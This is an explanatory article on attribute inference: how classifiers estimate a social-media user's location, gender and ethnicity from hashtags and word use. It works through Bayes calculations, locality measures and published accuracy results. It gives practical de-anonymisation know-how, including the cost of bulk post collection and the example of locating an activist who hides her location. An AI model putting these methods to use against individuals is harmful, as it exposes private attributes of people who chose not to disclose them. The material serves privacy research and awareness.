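# How classifiers infer a social-media user's location, gender and ethnicity from topic-tagged posts, and what advertisers gain from it

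## What a topic-tagged post gives away

Attribute inference means estimating a fact about a person, such as home state, gender or ethnicity, from other information the person has disclosed. On social media, that information is often the topics they post about. Supporters of a local team tend to live near it, and a street protest draws posts mostly from the city where it happens. A program that has counted who posts about which topics can use these patterns to estimate the location or gender of a user who stated neither. Such a program, usually called a classifier, takes a description of a user, here the list of topics they have posted about, and returns one value from a fixed list, such as Texas from the fifty states, normally with a probability. Much of the research concerns Twitter, renamed X in 2023, because most accounts there are public.

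### The hashtag as a search index

A hashtag is a word or phrase with a # sign in front of it, such as #RedSox. According to X's *How to use hashtags*, hashtags are used to index posts by topic. Clicking on one brings up other posts that carry it, and anyone who searches for the tag may find a post from a public account. The author of a post probably writes for followers or other people watching the same game, but a stranger can also start from the topic and use the tag to list the names of people who post about it.

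Georgiou, El Abbadi and Yan (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Community-Aware Trending Topic Detection in Online Social Media*, define a search function that returns every user who has mentioned a given topic or, for several topics, every user who has mentioned all of them. A topic here is any hashtag, keyword or trending phrase under which anyone can find posts by many users, so leaving off the # sign does not keep a post from being found. One post is enough to put a user on the list. Georgiou and colleagues point out that people who are careful about which groups and pages they join may still end up in a group of this sort, made up of strangers who have only a topic in common.

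### Stated, observed and inferred attributes

A platform can obtain a user's location or gender in three ways. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, distinguishes them in its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), and the law firm Burges Salmon (2021) lists the same categories in a later summary. A stated attribute (the board calls it "provided") is one that the user typed in, such as an age on a profile. An observed attribute comes from using the service or a device, such as a phone's GPS coordinates or a connection's internet address, which roughly indicates its location. An inferred attribute is one that somebody has worked out from stated or observed data. Under this scheme, a post about #RedSox is observed data, while the conclusion that its author lives in Boston is an inference.

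A user who wants to stay hidden has more control over observed data than over what others infer. *Multifaceted Privacy* (Zakhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a #BlackLivesMatter activist who does not want the police to know where she lives. She can switch off the location tag on her posts and connect through Tor, software that conceals her internet address. But if she often posts about events in Montpelier, Vermont, a reader will still conclude that she most probably lives there.

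The location a platform observes is sometimes, but not always, better evidence than one inferred from topics. On 21 November 2025 X began to display the country in which an account is based. The country is the default, according to Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025); users can show a wider region instead, but there appears to be no way to hide the location altogether. The label can be wrong because it rests mainly on the internet address, as Privacy Guides' *X (Twitter) Now Shows Your Account's Country/Region* (2025) explains, and X adds a warning when the address belongs to a virtual private network, a service that gives its customers an address somewhere else. But the label can also correct a wrong inference. Huo (2025), reporting for NPR, described accounts that seemed to belong to British citizens with opinions on Scottish independence. The researcher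 Darren Linvill had long suspected the Iranian government of running them, and one that a topic-based classifier would have placed in Britain now carried the label "Connected via Iran Android App".

However, the label gives only the country or region, so a stranger who wants to know the state or city still has to infer it.

### From a topic to a probability

Topic-based inference relies on the topic distribution, which is the share of a topic's posters who have each value of an attribute, such as ethnicity. Zakhary and colleagues illustrate it with a distribution for #BlackLivesMatter in which 50% of the posters are Black, 25% White, 15% Hispanic and 10% Asian. An attacker who knows only that someone posted with that tag would estimate a 50% chance that the person is Black.

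How much the attacker learns from the tag depends on the base rate, the share of all users who have the attribute value. The tag would not have changed the estimate if half of all users on the platform were Black, but it would have changed it a great deal if a tenth were.

Bayes's rule connects the two. It gives the posterior, meaning the probability of an attribute value once the user's posts have come into account. Suppose that 10% of a platform's users live in Texas, and that 2% of Texans but only 0.2% of everyone else post a certain tag. Then:

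P(Texas | tag) = P(tag | Texas) × P(Texas) ÷ P(tag)

= (0.02 × 0.10) ÷ (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

For example, out of 100,000 users, 10,000 are Texans, and 200 of those Texans post the tag. So do 180 of the other 90,000 users. A search for the tag therefore returns 380 users, 53% of whom are Texan.

The figure is not higher, even though Texans are ten times as likely to post the tag, because there are nine times as many non-Texans. In a state with only 1% of the users, the same posting habits would yield 20 residents and 198 outsiders, and the posterior would be about 9%. If a place is small, an attacker who assumes that everyone using its tag lives there can be wrong about most of them, even when the tag is highly local.

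Additional posts can strengthen an inference. In the Texan example, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9, and one tag multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 9. A second tag of equal strength raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of 92%. Multiplying again assumes that Texans who post the first tag are no more likely than other Texans to post the second, and that the same is true among non-Texans. Two tags about the same football team would violate this assumption, because the second adds little new information. A classifier that multiplies whether or not the assumption holds is called naive Bayes. Georgiou and colleagues, who use it, note that it is decent at picking the most likely value but bad at estimating the probability. They therefore count an inference as successful only when the probability passes a high threshold, such as 75% or 85%. The two tags together would pass either threshold,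 but a single tag, at 53%, would not.

The attacker also needs base rates. Georgiou and colleagues suggest taking them from a census for location, from the platform's published statistics for age, and from users who display their gender for gender. The census is the least reliable of these because a platform's users are not a cross-section of the population. Zakhary and colleagues estimated that men wrote 66% of a sample of tweets from 2017, so a census figure of one half would have been too low.

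### Training, testing and ground truth

The 2% and the 0.2% in the example are made up. A real classifier has to estimate such figures from training data, a set of users whose attributes are already known. Its developers then try it on test data, a different set of users with known attributes that they kept out of the training. Testing it on the training users would be misleading. Suppose a tag occurs once in the training data, in a post by someone from Ohio. The classifier will learn that 100% of people who use the tag are from Ohio, and a test on that same person will come out right, although the classifier has learned nothing that would help with anyone else.

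An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. In the 2017 sample just mentioned, always guessing "male" would be correct for about 66% of the tweets, and always guessing "California" would be correct for 15% of the tweets that carried a location. An accuracy of 66% would therefore be no better than the baseline for gender but more than four times the baseline for location.

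Both comparisons require ground truth, the users' real attributes, to check the guesses against, and much of the research is weakest on this point. One source is what users choose to publish. In a test of location inference by Georgiou and colleagues, 11.8% of the users had a public location, so the check could cover only them. But people who publish their city may well write about it more than people who keep it private, and the
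second group's privacy is at stake. Location tags on posts raise the same doubt.

Zakhary and colleagues took their gender and ethnicity labels from another classifier, which guesses from the language of a post. This takes little effort and covers everybody, but it builds one set of guesses on another. If the language classifier tends to mistake women who write about sport for men, sports topics will look more male than they are, and testing against the same labels will not reveal the mistake.

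Asking users directly is a slower but better way to check inferred labels. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, asked survey participants to log in to X and look up the gender the platform had assigned them. Among those who had not specified a gender when they registered, 47 of 367 women (13%) and 25 of 355 men (7%) said the label was wrong. By their answers, X was right for about 90% of the two groups together, while always guessing "female" would have been right for 51%. That is a good result for X, but it doesn't measure what hashtags alone can reveal, because X uses the whole profile and all activity. The error rate was much higher among the 86 respondents whom the survey classed as non-cisgender, of whom 34 (40%) reported a wrong label. A classifier that allows only "male" and "female" cannot correctly label a user who is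 neither. Zakhary and colleagues also used only these two labels, which they attributed to the limits of the available models.

### Three attackers

Researchers use "attacker" for anyone who infers an attribute that the user did not disclose, whatever the motive. The data available to an attacker depends heavily on who the attacker is.

The platform has the most information about a user. X says in its account of how it processes data that it infers interests, age and gender, among other things, and uses them to select advertisements and rank posts. Besides public posts, its inputs include location information, clicks on links, cookies, data from advertising partners, and the accounts a user exchanges direct messages with. When another website embeds a post from X, X may also receive the page's address and the visitor's IP address. Topics are therefore one of many signals the platform has,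 and often not the strongest one for location.

An advertiser who buys through the platform sees far less, and mostly in totals. The *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* give the example of a shoe seller who wants to reach single men aged 30 to 45 between five and eight in the evening. The seller picks these criteria from a menu, and the platform finds the men. Afterwards the platform gives the seller statistics, such as the demographic make-up of the people who interacted with the advertisement, but no list of names. However, if a man clicks through and orders a pair of shoes, the seller can tell that the platform placed him in that audience.

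To buy such an advertisement on X, the advertiser chooses an objective, such as sales, then an audience, a bid and a budget. The advertiser can filter the audience by demographic features, interests and the conversations people take part in, and can also supply a custom list. The advertisement then enters an auction against others aimed at the same audience, and X weighs each one's bid and relevance. The winner pays only about what it needed to beat the runner-up. In the example from X's *Bidding and auctions FAQs*, a bid of $1.40 beats an otherwise identical advertisement at $1.00, and the winner pays $1.01, but only if the viewer does what the campaign is paying for.

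The outsider has no access to the platform's records and no menu to pick from. Zakhary and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can collect the public posts on every topic but has no other information, such as a second profile elsewhere under the same name. They also assume that the target has switched off location tags and hidden her internet address. Real outsiders often know more. A profile photograph may reveal the target's gender, and knowing her gender can make a guess about her location more accurate.

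The outsider does need posts in bulk. Until 2026, developers who wanted to fetch them automatically chose between flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, April 2026). X now charges half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile, and it caps pay-per-use plans at three million posts a month, which would cost $15,000. Commercial users still need a separate enterprise plan. At the pay-per-use rates, a thousand posts by one person cost $5. If each of the 380 people in the Texan example had posted the tag once, their posts and profiles together would cost $5.70. The paid interface also supplies trending topics by location.

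## Measuring how local a word or hashtag is, 2008 to 2013

Before an attacker can infer a location from a topic, someone has to measure the topic's locality, or how strongly its posts cluster in one place. Researchers measured locality first for search engine queries, then for words in tweets, and then for hashtags. Their accuracy figures are out of date, because language models that read whole post histories have superseded word-counting classifiers since 2023. The locality measures still help explain why some topics reveal more about a user's location than others.

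### A centre and a rate of decline

In 2008 Backstrom, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Spatial Variation in Search Engine Queries*, analysed the complete query logs of the search engine Yahoo. They used the internet address behind each search to put all the searches for a term on a map. Their model gives each term a centre and assumes that the term becomes rarer with distance d from it:

frequency at distance d = C × d^(−α)

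C is the frequency near the centre, and α (alpha) sets how quickly it falls with distance. The map of searches alone was enough to place large classes of queries within a few miles of their natural centres.

Cheng, Caverlee and Lee (2010), in *You Are Where You Tweet*, fitted the same formula to words in tweets. The word "rockets" peaks near Houston, the home of NASA and of a basketball team called the Rockets, and becomes less frequent with distance. For "redsox", after Boston's baseball team, they found a C of 0.139 and an α of 1.45, so going ten times as far from the centre divides the word's frequency by 10^1.45, or about 28. "Tortilla" has a lower α of 1.04, so going ten times as far divides its frequency by only 11. It is also rarer near its centre, with a C of 0.012. Both differences mean that an attacker would learn more from "redsox". The formula does not suit a word like "basketball",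 which has many centres.

The formula gives an infinite frequency at the centre, where d is zero, so C is really the frequency one unit of distance away. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) avoids this problem for place names by assuming that frequency is constant within a certain radius and declines only beyond it.

To fit the formula to a word, Cheng and colleagues divided the map of the continental United States into squares of two degrees by two. They tried a centre in each square and looked for the C and α that made the observed pattern of cities using and not using the word most probable. They then repeated the search on a finer grid around the best square. The process took less than a minute per word on a single computer. Most of the centres make sense. The centre for "casino" was in Las Vegas, and the one for "canyon" was almost in the middle of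 the Grand Canyon. But the centre for "redsox" was in the Atlantic, about 50 miles east of Boston, and the one for "tortilla" was in Mexico, a hundred miles south of the Texan border. This may be because all the data came from American cities, so there was no data from beyond the coast or the border to keep the centres inside the country.

### From a user's words to a city

Cheng and colleagues wanted to locate the many Twitter users who gave no usable location. In a sample of more than a million profiles, collected from September 2009 to January 2010, 74% had a location that was missing, too general ("California") or nonsensical ("Wonderland"). They trained the classifier on 130,689 people in the continental United States who had named their city, and tested it on 5,119 others whose profiles carried coordinates, usually from a smartphone. Each test user had posted at least 1,000 tweets,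 while the training data averaged about 32 tweets per person.

The classifier first discards very common words such as "the", along with user names and links, and merges variant spellings such as "awesoome" and "awesooome". It keeps the 25,987 words that occur at least 50 times. For each word it then calculates what share of the uses came from each city. This is a topic distribution with a word in place of the topic. To locate a user, the classifier goes through all the words in the user's tweets and adds up the shares:

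score of a city = sum, over the user's words, of the city's share of each word

A word that the user has written five times counts five times, and the city with the highest score is the estimated location. The 2010 paper treats the score as a probability. Its expanded version, *A Content-Driven Framework for Geolocating Microblog Users* (Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, 2013), calls it a likelihood score, which is more accurate because the sum has no fixed upper limit.

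This first version placed only 10% of the test users within 100 miles of their real location, and its average error was 1,773 miles. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 30% of uses of "rockets" come from Houston and 4% from Los Angeles, and that ordinary words such as "august" and "peace" follow the population, with 2% from Houston and 5% from Los Angeles. A Houston resident writes "rockets" five times and 500 ordinary words. Houston scores 5 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.02 = 11.5, and Los Angeles scores 5 × 0.04 + 500 × 0.05 = 25.2. Los Angeles wins because the 500 ordinary words outweigh the five uses of "rockets". Naive Bayes would avoid this problem because it multiplies, and a word that is equally common everywhere multiplies the odds by one. In a sum, each ordinary word adds slightly more to the largest city's score than to any other city's.

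To filter out words that were not local, Cheng and colleagues labelled 11,004 dictionary words by hand as local or not, then trained a second classifier to tell the two apart using each word's C, α, centre coordinates and number of occurrences. Cut-offs for C and α alone would have caused many errors, because a rare word can appear to have a sharp centre by chance. In cross-validation, where each word is classified by a version trained without it, precision and recall were both 98.8%. Those figures are less impressive if most dictionary words are not local, because guessing "not local" would then usually be right. The researchers also ran the classifier on the remaining 14,983 words, many of them slang or names found in no dictionary, and it marked 3,183 as local.

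When the sum included only local words, the share of users placed within 100 miles of their actual location rose from 10% to 50%, and the average error fell to 539 miles.

### Filling the gaps between cities

One problem remained. If nobody in a small town near Houston happened to write "rockets" in the sample, the town's share is zero, the same as for a town in Maine. Smoothing replaces such zeros with small positive values. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, all on top of the local-word filter:

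| Method | Users within 100 miles | Average error (miles) | Within 100 miles with the best of five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 10.1% | 1,773 | 47.6% |
| Local words only | 49.8% | 539 | 78.1% |
| Local words, add-one smoothing | 48.0% | 588 | 74.5% |
| Local words, state smoothing | 50.2% | 551 | 78.3% |
| Local words, neighbourhood smoothing | 51.0% | 536 | 78.8% |
| Local words, fitted curve | 25.0% | 719 | 48.6% |
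| Local words, many-peaked curve | 50.7% | 546 | 53.9% |

Add-one smoothing adds one to each city's count for every word. It ignores geography, so the town near Houston gains no more than the one in Maine, and it made the results slightly worse. State smoothing mixes a city's own share with the average for its state. Neighbourhood smoothing does the same with a one-degree grid square, about the size of a county, and the eight squares around it. This worked best because a city is often closer to the next state than to the far end of its own. Its gain over local words alone was only 1.2 percentage points, or about 60 of the 5,119 users.

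Model-based smoothing, the papers' name for replacing the counts with the fitted curve, did far worse. It takes each city's share from C × d^(−α), and it undid more than 60% of the gain from the filter. The formula was good enough to pick out local words but too crude to replace the data on where people used them. Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss to the curve flattening small local peaks that help to locate people. "Rockets", for instance, is also the name of the University of Toledo's teams in Ohio, but a curve centred on Houston has no second peak. In the 2013 version they gave every city its own peak, and accuracy recovered to 50.7%.

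The classifier placed half the users within 100 miles of their true location, but its average error was 536 miles, so its errors for the other half must have averaged nearly 1,000 miles or more. An attacker who acted on a single guess would have about a 50% chance of being within 100 miles. A list of guesses was more useful, because for 90% of users at least one of the classifier's top ten cities was that close.

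The number of tweets also mattered, though less than one might expect. With 100 tweets per user, the classifier placed more than 40% within 100 miles, compared with 50% for 1,000 tweets, and the average error was 670 miles instead of 539. One user from Salt Lake City illustrates the progress. After ten tweets the top guess was Chicago. After 100, Salt Lake City had overtaken Chicago, but so had Milwaukee and several places in California. It took first place by 300 tweets and had a clear lead by 500. (Adding the posts of users' friends, which Cheng and colleagues also tried, made little difference.)

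By comparison, the words of a single tweet are of little use for locating a user. Dredze, Osborne and Kambadur (2016), in *Geolocation for Twitter*, trained a classifier on some 26 million tweets to choose among almost 3,000 cities worldwide. Using the words of one tweet, it chose the right city 2.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for always choosing the most common city.

### Focus, entropy and spread

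A hashtag is a more deliberate signal than an ordinary word, since the author chose it to mark the topic. In *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Online Memes* (2013), Kamath, Caverlee and colleagues measured the locality of hashtags in two billion tweets with coordinates, from February 2011 to October 2012. They divided the globe into 10-by-10-kilometre squares and counted how often each tag occurred in each square. Of 27 million different tags, they kept the 99,015 that occurred at least 50 times in total and at least five times in a single square.

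They used three measures. Focus is the largest share of a tag's posts that comes from any one place. Entropy describes how evenly the posts are scattered:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is each place's share and the sum runs over all places. The unit is the bit. A tag that occurs in one place has an entropy of zero, and a tag shared equally by two places has an entropy of one bit.

A tag with 97% of its posts in one city and 1% in each of three others has an entropy of −(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits. If each of the four cities had 25% of the posts, the entropy would be −4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used cities, which is about 1.2 for the first tag and 4 for the second. An attacker who always guesses the top city would correctly locate 97% of the posts with the first tag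 and 25% of those with the second.

Unlike focus, entropy takes the lower-ranked places into account. Suppose two tags each have half of their posts in Denver. The first has the other half in Chicago, for an entropy of 1 bit, while the second has 1% in each of fifty other cities, for an entropy of 3.8 bits. Both have a focus of 0.5. But if Denver turns out to be wrong, the attacker knows that a post with the first tag came from Chicago, and still has fifty equally likely cities to choose from for a post with the second.

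Neither measure depends on how far apart the places are, so Kamath and colleagues added spread, the average distance of a tag's posts from their geographic midpoint. In their example, one tag is split equally between Austin and Dallas and another between Los Angeles and New York. Both have a focus of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, but the spread is about 90 miles for the first and about 1,200 for the second. Even without knowing the city, an attacker could place users of the first tag in Texas.

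Most of the tags were fairly local. About half had at least 50% of their posts in a single square, and between a fifth and a quarter occurred in one square only. Half had a spread of less than 400 miles. Kamath and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Share of tags | Spread (miles) | Median focus | Entropy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local interest | 60% | 0–700 | 0.79 | 1 bit | #ramadanmovies |
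| Regional and event-driven | 15% | 700–1,000 | 0.44 | 3 bits | #iowadebate |
| Worldwide | 25% | 1,000–4,000 | 0.28 | 4 bits | #timessquareball |

"Local" is used loosely here, because a tag with a spread of 700 miles can cover a large country. One of the tags in the group is #volunteer4betterindia. The more often people used a tag, the lower its focus and the greater its spread. This limits the attack, because the fewest people post the tags that reveal the most about an individual.

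The time of a post could also help to distinguish between two cities that have equal shares of a tag overall, because tags tended to move from city to city instead of appearing everywhere at once. A tag might become popular in Dallas and then in Austin, reach its widest range 10 to 20 minutes after its peak, and then shrink back to the place where it had been most popular. Within any ten-minute interval around the peak, the average focus was above 0.8, well above the median of 0.57 over a tag's whole life.

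### Locality and the base rate

Neither focus nor entropy takes the base rate into account, so either can make a tag look more revealing than it is. Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014), in *Text-Based Twitter User Geolocation Prediction*, trained a classifier on tweets in many languages. It predicted Istanbul for everyone who wrote in Turkish, and was right for 54% of them. A Turkish hashtag with a focus of 0.54 on Istanbul would therefore add nothing to what can be inferred from the language alone. Among users who wrote in English, the most common city accounted for only 2%, so the same focus on a city such as Pittsburgh would be strong evidence.

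Han and colleagues chose their local words by information gain ratio, a measure that reflects the base rate. The measure takes the entropy of the city for users in general and calculates how much it falls once it is known whether a user has written the word. It then divides that reduction by the entropy of the word's own presence or absence, which keeps frequent words from dominating. A word that people use equally everywhere scores zero. On a set of North American users, choosing words this way beat earlier methods by 10.6 percentage points and reduced the median error by 209 kilometres.

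### Who tags their location

All of this work relied on the small minority of people who had disclosed their location. Cheng and colleagues found coordinates on fewer than 0.42% of tweets, and Kamath and colleagues put the figure at about 1%.

Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, checked whether the minority of users whose tweets carried GPS coordinates was typical. In the ten largest American metropolitan areas, they compared these users with users who had only named a city in their profile. They estimated age and gender from first names, using official records of how many boys and girls received each name each year. The GPS group was two years younger on average and 51.5% female, compared with 49.3% for the other group. It also used more local slang, about 39 words in every 100,000 compared with 26.

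The difference that most affected accuracy was that the GPS group posted more. A classifier located both groups about equally well when it compared users with the same number of tweets. But a test on GPS users includes more people with long post histories, who are easier to locate, so the accuracy it measures is probably too high for the rest of the population. The same objection applies more strongly to Cheng and colleagues' test, because its users had 1,000 tweets each.

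Pavalanathan and Eisenstein also found that the classifier did better on men than on women and on older users than on younger ones, and that it did best on men over 40. Older men often mentioned local names, above all sports teams such as the Mets or the Astros, while younger people used slang that was less distinctive of a place. This finding may be partly circular, because the researchers relied in part on the words in the tweets to decide who was male, and sports words could have counted towards both gender and location. However, they got broadly similar results when they used first names alone.

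It is harder to tell how well such classifiers work on people who never share a location, because there is nothing to check the guesses against. Han and colleagues found that a classifier trained on tweets with coordinates also worked on tweets without them, and that adding tweets without coordinates raised the share of users placed in the right city from 12.6% to 28.0%. But the added tweets came from the same users, all of whom had geotagged some of their posts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (2019) reports that people who geotag their posts are also more likely to state a location in their profile, so classifiers have learned mostly from people whose location an attacker could look up. The results may not hold for people who never share one.

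### Interests away from home

A topic's locality is useful only if the people who post about it live where it is popular. Cheng and colleagues mention exceptions, such as New Yorkers who write about a basketball game in Los Angeles or an earthquake in Haiti, and people who travel or have more than one home. They suspected that some of their largest errors came from users who wrote only about global topics. Others may have come from false profile locations used as ground truth. During the Iranian protests of 2009, for example, some users elsewhere listed Iran as their location out of sympathy, so a classifier that correctly placed one of them in New York would be marked wrong.

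Kamath and colleagues' figures have a related weakness, because the coordinates on a tweet record where somebody posted it, which may not be where that person lives. A festival's hashtag could have a focus close to 1 even if most of the people who posted it had flown in.

An attacker can't rely on the classifier's probabilities to weed out bad guesses either. When Han and colleagues ranked their estimates by probability, those at the top were among the least accurate. They were often for users who had written few local words, whom the classifier assigned to the city with the highest base rate. A probability threshold like those Georgiou and colleagues later used, such as 75%, could have let many of these through. The ratio between the probabilities of the first and second guesses predicted accuracy much better.

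### How fast local vocabulary ages

A classifier that relied on ordinary words lost little accuracy as its training data aged, even though teams move and slang changes. Han and colleagues tested theirs on tweets from March 2013, more than a year after its training data. The share of users it placed in the right city fell only from 28.0% to 26.8%, and the share within 100 miles rose slightly, from 49.2% to 51.0%. The accuracy of a classifier that read only the location field in profiles fell more, from 40.5% to 32.6%, largely because more users had left the field empty. *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence* (2013), which combined tweets with profile data, reports a loss of 6% over four months.

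Dredze and colleagues found a steeper decline for single tweets. Their largest classifier, which also used profiles and time zones, identified the correct city for 33.0% of tweets from the training period but 26.6% from the next six months. Most of the drop came within the first week, too soon for the language to have changed much. For users who were not in the training data, accuracy was 18.6%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise particular users, as in the earlier example of the tag that occurs once in the training data, and its accuracy fell as new users arrived. Updating it continually with 1% of new geotagged tweets restored its accuracy, and a new classifier trained only on that 1% matched the old one within 20 days.

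Hashtags probably go out of date much faster than words. Han and colleagues left hashtags out of their classifier, so its stability is little evidence about how long hashtags stay useful. They also warned that topics tied to events such as the Olympics or the playoffs soon lose their value for locating people. Kamath and colleagues found that hashtags that peaked within two days of first appearing got, on average, more than half of their posts in the first two hours.

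## Inferring gender and ethnicity from what people write and like, 2010 to 2018

A phone can attach coordinates to a tweet but not the user's gender or ethnicity, and Twitter profiles had no field for either. Researchers therefore needed another source for the labels (the known attribute values of the training users) used to train a classifier. Every source they tried left out part of the population or mislabelled some of it.

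### Where the labels came from

Some users reveal their gender in their profile description, with a phrase such as "mother to 3 boys" or "just a dude". For *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (2011), Burger, Henderson and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,000 users and found such an obvious cue in only 150. Women wrote 105 of the 150 (70%), although they made up 55% of all the users with a known gender. A training set built on such phrases would contain too many women and leave out users who don't mention their gender.

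To get their own gender labels, Burger and colleagues followed links from Twitter users' profiles to their blogs. Blog sites often asked bloggers to pick a gender from a menu, and the researchers copied these answers to label about 184,000 Twitter users. Of the 150 people whose profile description contained a gender cue, 136 had also picked a gender on their blog, and it matched the cue in every case. The labels are therefore probably accurate for most people, though someone who misstates their gender in one place may well do so in the other.

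Photographs are another source of labels. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) uses labels that Liu and Ruths had obtained by showing each profile picture to three paid workers. They labelled a user only if all three workers agreed. This prevents many mistakes, but it presumably also excludes users whose picture shows a cat, a cartoon or an ambiguous face. Of the 50,000 users they started with, 12,681 received a label.

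One method of inferring ethnicity looks up the user's surname in the United States census, which gives the ethnic make-up of everyone with that name. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) could match only 66% of their users this way. Another method gives each tweet the ethnic mix of the area it came from. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar object that census figures go out of date, and that this method also has the known problems of using location tags and applying census figures to Twitter users.

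Many studies paid annotators to guess from a user's profile and tweets. Burger and colleagues tested how well people can guess gender from tweets alone. The average answer was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% for always answering "female", and a majority vote of five annotators was right 65.7% of the time. Some annotators were careless, but even among those who gave at least 100 answers, fewer than 5% did better than a classifier given the same tweets. An annotator's label may therefore reflect a stereotype. Datasets labeled this way also shrink as people delete or lock their accounts. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar reused two of them, only 362 of 770 users were left in one and 3,380 of 5,000 in the other.

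Asking people directly avoids most of these errors. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar paid survey participants $3 each to state their ethnicity and provide their Twitter name. They then dropped 22 people who admitted they had not been truthful about the account, and 10 accounts belonging to celebrities. The method's main weakness is that it reaches only people willing to share their account with researchers.

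The option that takes the least work is to let one classifier label the training data for another, as in the topic-based attack of 2019. Burger and colleagues also tried this. Their first classifier, trained on half their users, was 91.1% accurate. They used it to label the other half, then trained a new classifier on everyone, which was 90.9% accurate. With real labels for both halves, accuracy was 92.0%.

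### A weight for every word

A word-weight classifier gives each word a number, which is positive if the word points to one gender and negative if it points to the other. To classify a user, it adds up the numbers for the words the user has written and compares the total with a threshold:

score = starting value + sum of the weights of the user's words

Naive Bayes is one such classifier, because taking logarithms turns its multiplications into additions. The starting value comes from the base rate. In Burger and colleagues' data 55% of the users were women, so the odds before any evidence were 0.55 ÷ 0.45 = 1.22, and the natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20. Among users who wrote "cute", 82.6% were women, which is odds of 4.75. The word therefore multiplies the odds by 4.75 ÷ 1.22 = 3.88, and its weight is the logarithm of 3.88, or 1.36. The same calculation gives these weights for other text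 in their data:

| Text in the user's tweets | Women among those who wrote it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| <3 (a heart) | 85.6% | +1.58 |
| cute | 82.6% | +1.36 |
| hair | 74.9% | +0.89 |
| love | 68.9% | +0.59 |
| http | 50.6% | −0.18 |
| Googl | 31.7% | −0.97 |

Suppose a user has written "cute", "hair" and "Googl". The score is 0.20 + 1.36 + 0.89 − 0.97 = 1.48, which corresponds to an 81% probability that the user is a woman. With a threshold of zero, or 50%, the classifier would label the user female. An attacker who wanted to be 85% sure would set the threshold at 1.73 and leave the user unclassified.

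"Googl" is in the table because Burger and colleagues used fragments of up to five characters as well as words and two-word phrases. Fragments also help with languages such as Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and a third of the users wrote mainly in a language other than English. The classifier used 15.6 million features, or individual facts, each either present or absent. Some point to a gender for unexpected reasons. "Http", for example, leans male, apparently because women more often left it off web addresses rather than because men posted more links.

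Burger and colleagues got better results from Balanced Winnow, a method that learns all the weights together instead of setting each one separately as naive Bayes does. It goes through the training users one at a time. When it gets a user wrong, or right by only a small margin, it shifts only the weights of that user's features towards the correct answer. It then repeats the pass with smaller adjustments. In an early trial on single words, it classified 74.0% of users correctly, compared with 67.0% for naive Bayes.

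The full version was tried on each part of the profile, for 18,380 users outside the training data:

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "female") | 54.9% |
| One tweet | 67.8% |
| Profile description | 71.2% |
| All tweets | 75.5% |
| Screen name | 77.1% |
| Tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% |
| Full name | 89.1% |
| All four | 92.0% |

Most of the 92.0% accuracy comes from the full name. For an attacker looking at an account under a pseudonym, the relevant figure is the 75.5% for tweets alone. At that accuracy, the classifier still makes a little over half as many errors as always guessing "female" would. Accuracy rose with the number of tweets, and the average user in the data had only 22, so more text might have raised it further. Only five of the 1,000 most informative features in the tweets pointed to men, so the classifier probably recognised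 many men by the absence of features that pointed to women.

*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) used much more text per person. The sample was nearly 75,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality test through the myPersonality application and volunteered their status updates. Everyone had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129. The classifier counted words and phrases of up to three words and divided each count by the person's total, so that writing more did not in itself change the score. A support vector machine set the weights by looking for the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two groups.

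Schwartz and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the gender of 91.9% of the users they had kept for testing, a quarter of the total. Always guessing "female" would have been right for 62%, and a version that relied on word lists compiled by psychologists was right for 78.4%. Women wrote "excited" and "love you" more often, while men more often wrote "xbox" and swear words. Phrases helped because some differences do not show in single words. For example, men put "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" more often than women put it before "husband" or "boyfriend".

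### Ethnicity, one group at a time

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar built the same kind of classifier for ethnicity. Their features were the 32,142 words that at least 1% of their users had written, taken from each person's latest 3,200 tweets. They trained four classifiers, each of which separates one group from everyone else, using logistic regression. This method learns the weights together and converts the score into a probability:

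probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Words with high weights included "naw", "bout" and "beyonce" for Black users, "latina" for Latino users, "pho" for Asian users, and "seriously" and "pumped" for white users.

Of the 3,937 users in the analysis, 81% were white, partly because one of the surveys admitted only white participants. A classifier that never labelled anyone Asian would have been right for 96% of the users, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar used the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For the Asian classifier, this is the probability that a random Asian user gets a higher score than a random user who is not Asian. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. They compared the words with NamePrism, software that estimates ethnicity from how a surname is formed, and then combined the surname with everything they could extract from the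 text:

| Group | Users | AUC, words | AUC, surname | AUC, all text and surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 374 | 0.866 | 0.681 | 0.884 |
| Latino | 241 | 0.708 | 0.740 | 0.781 |
| Asian | 140 | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.832 |
| White | 3,182 | 0.795 | 0.719 | 0.825 |

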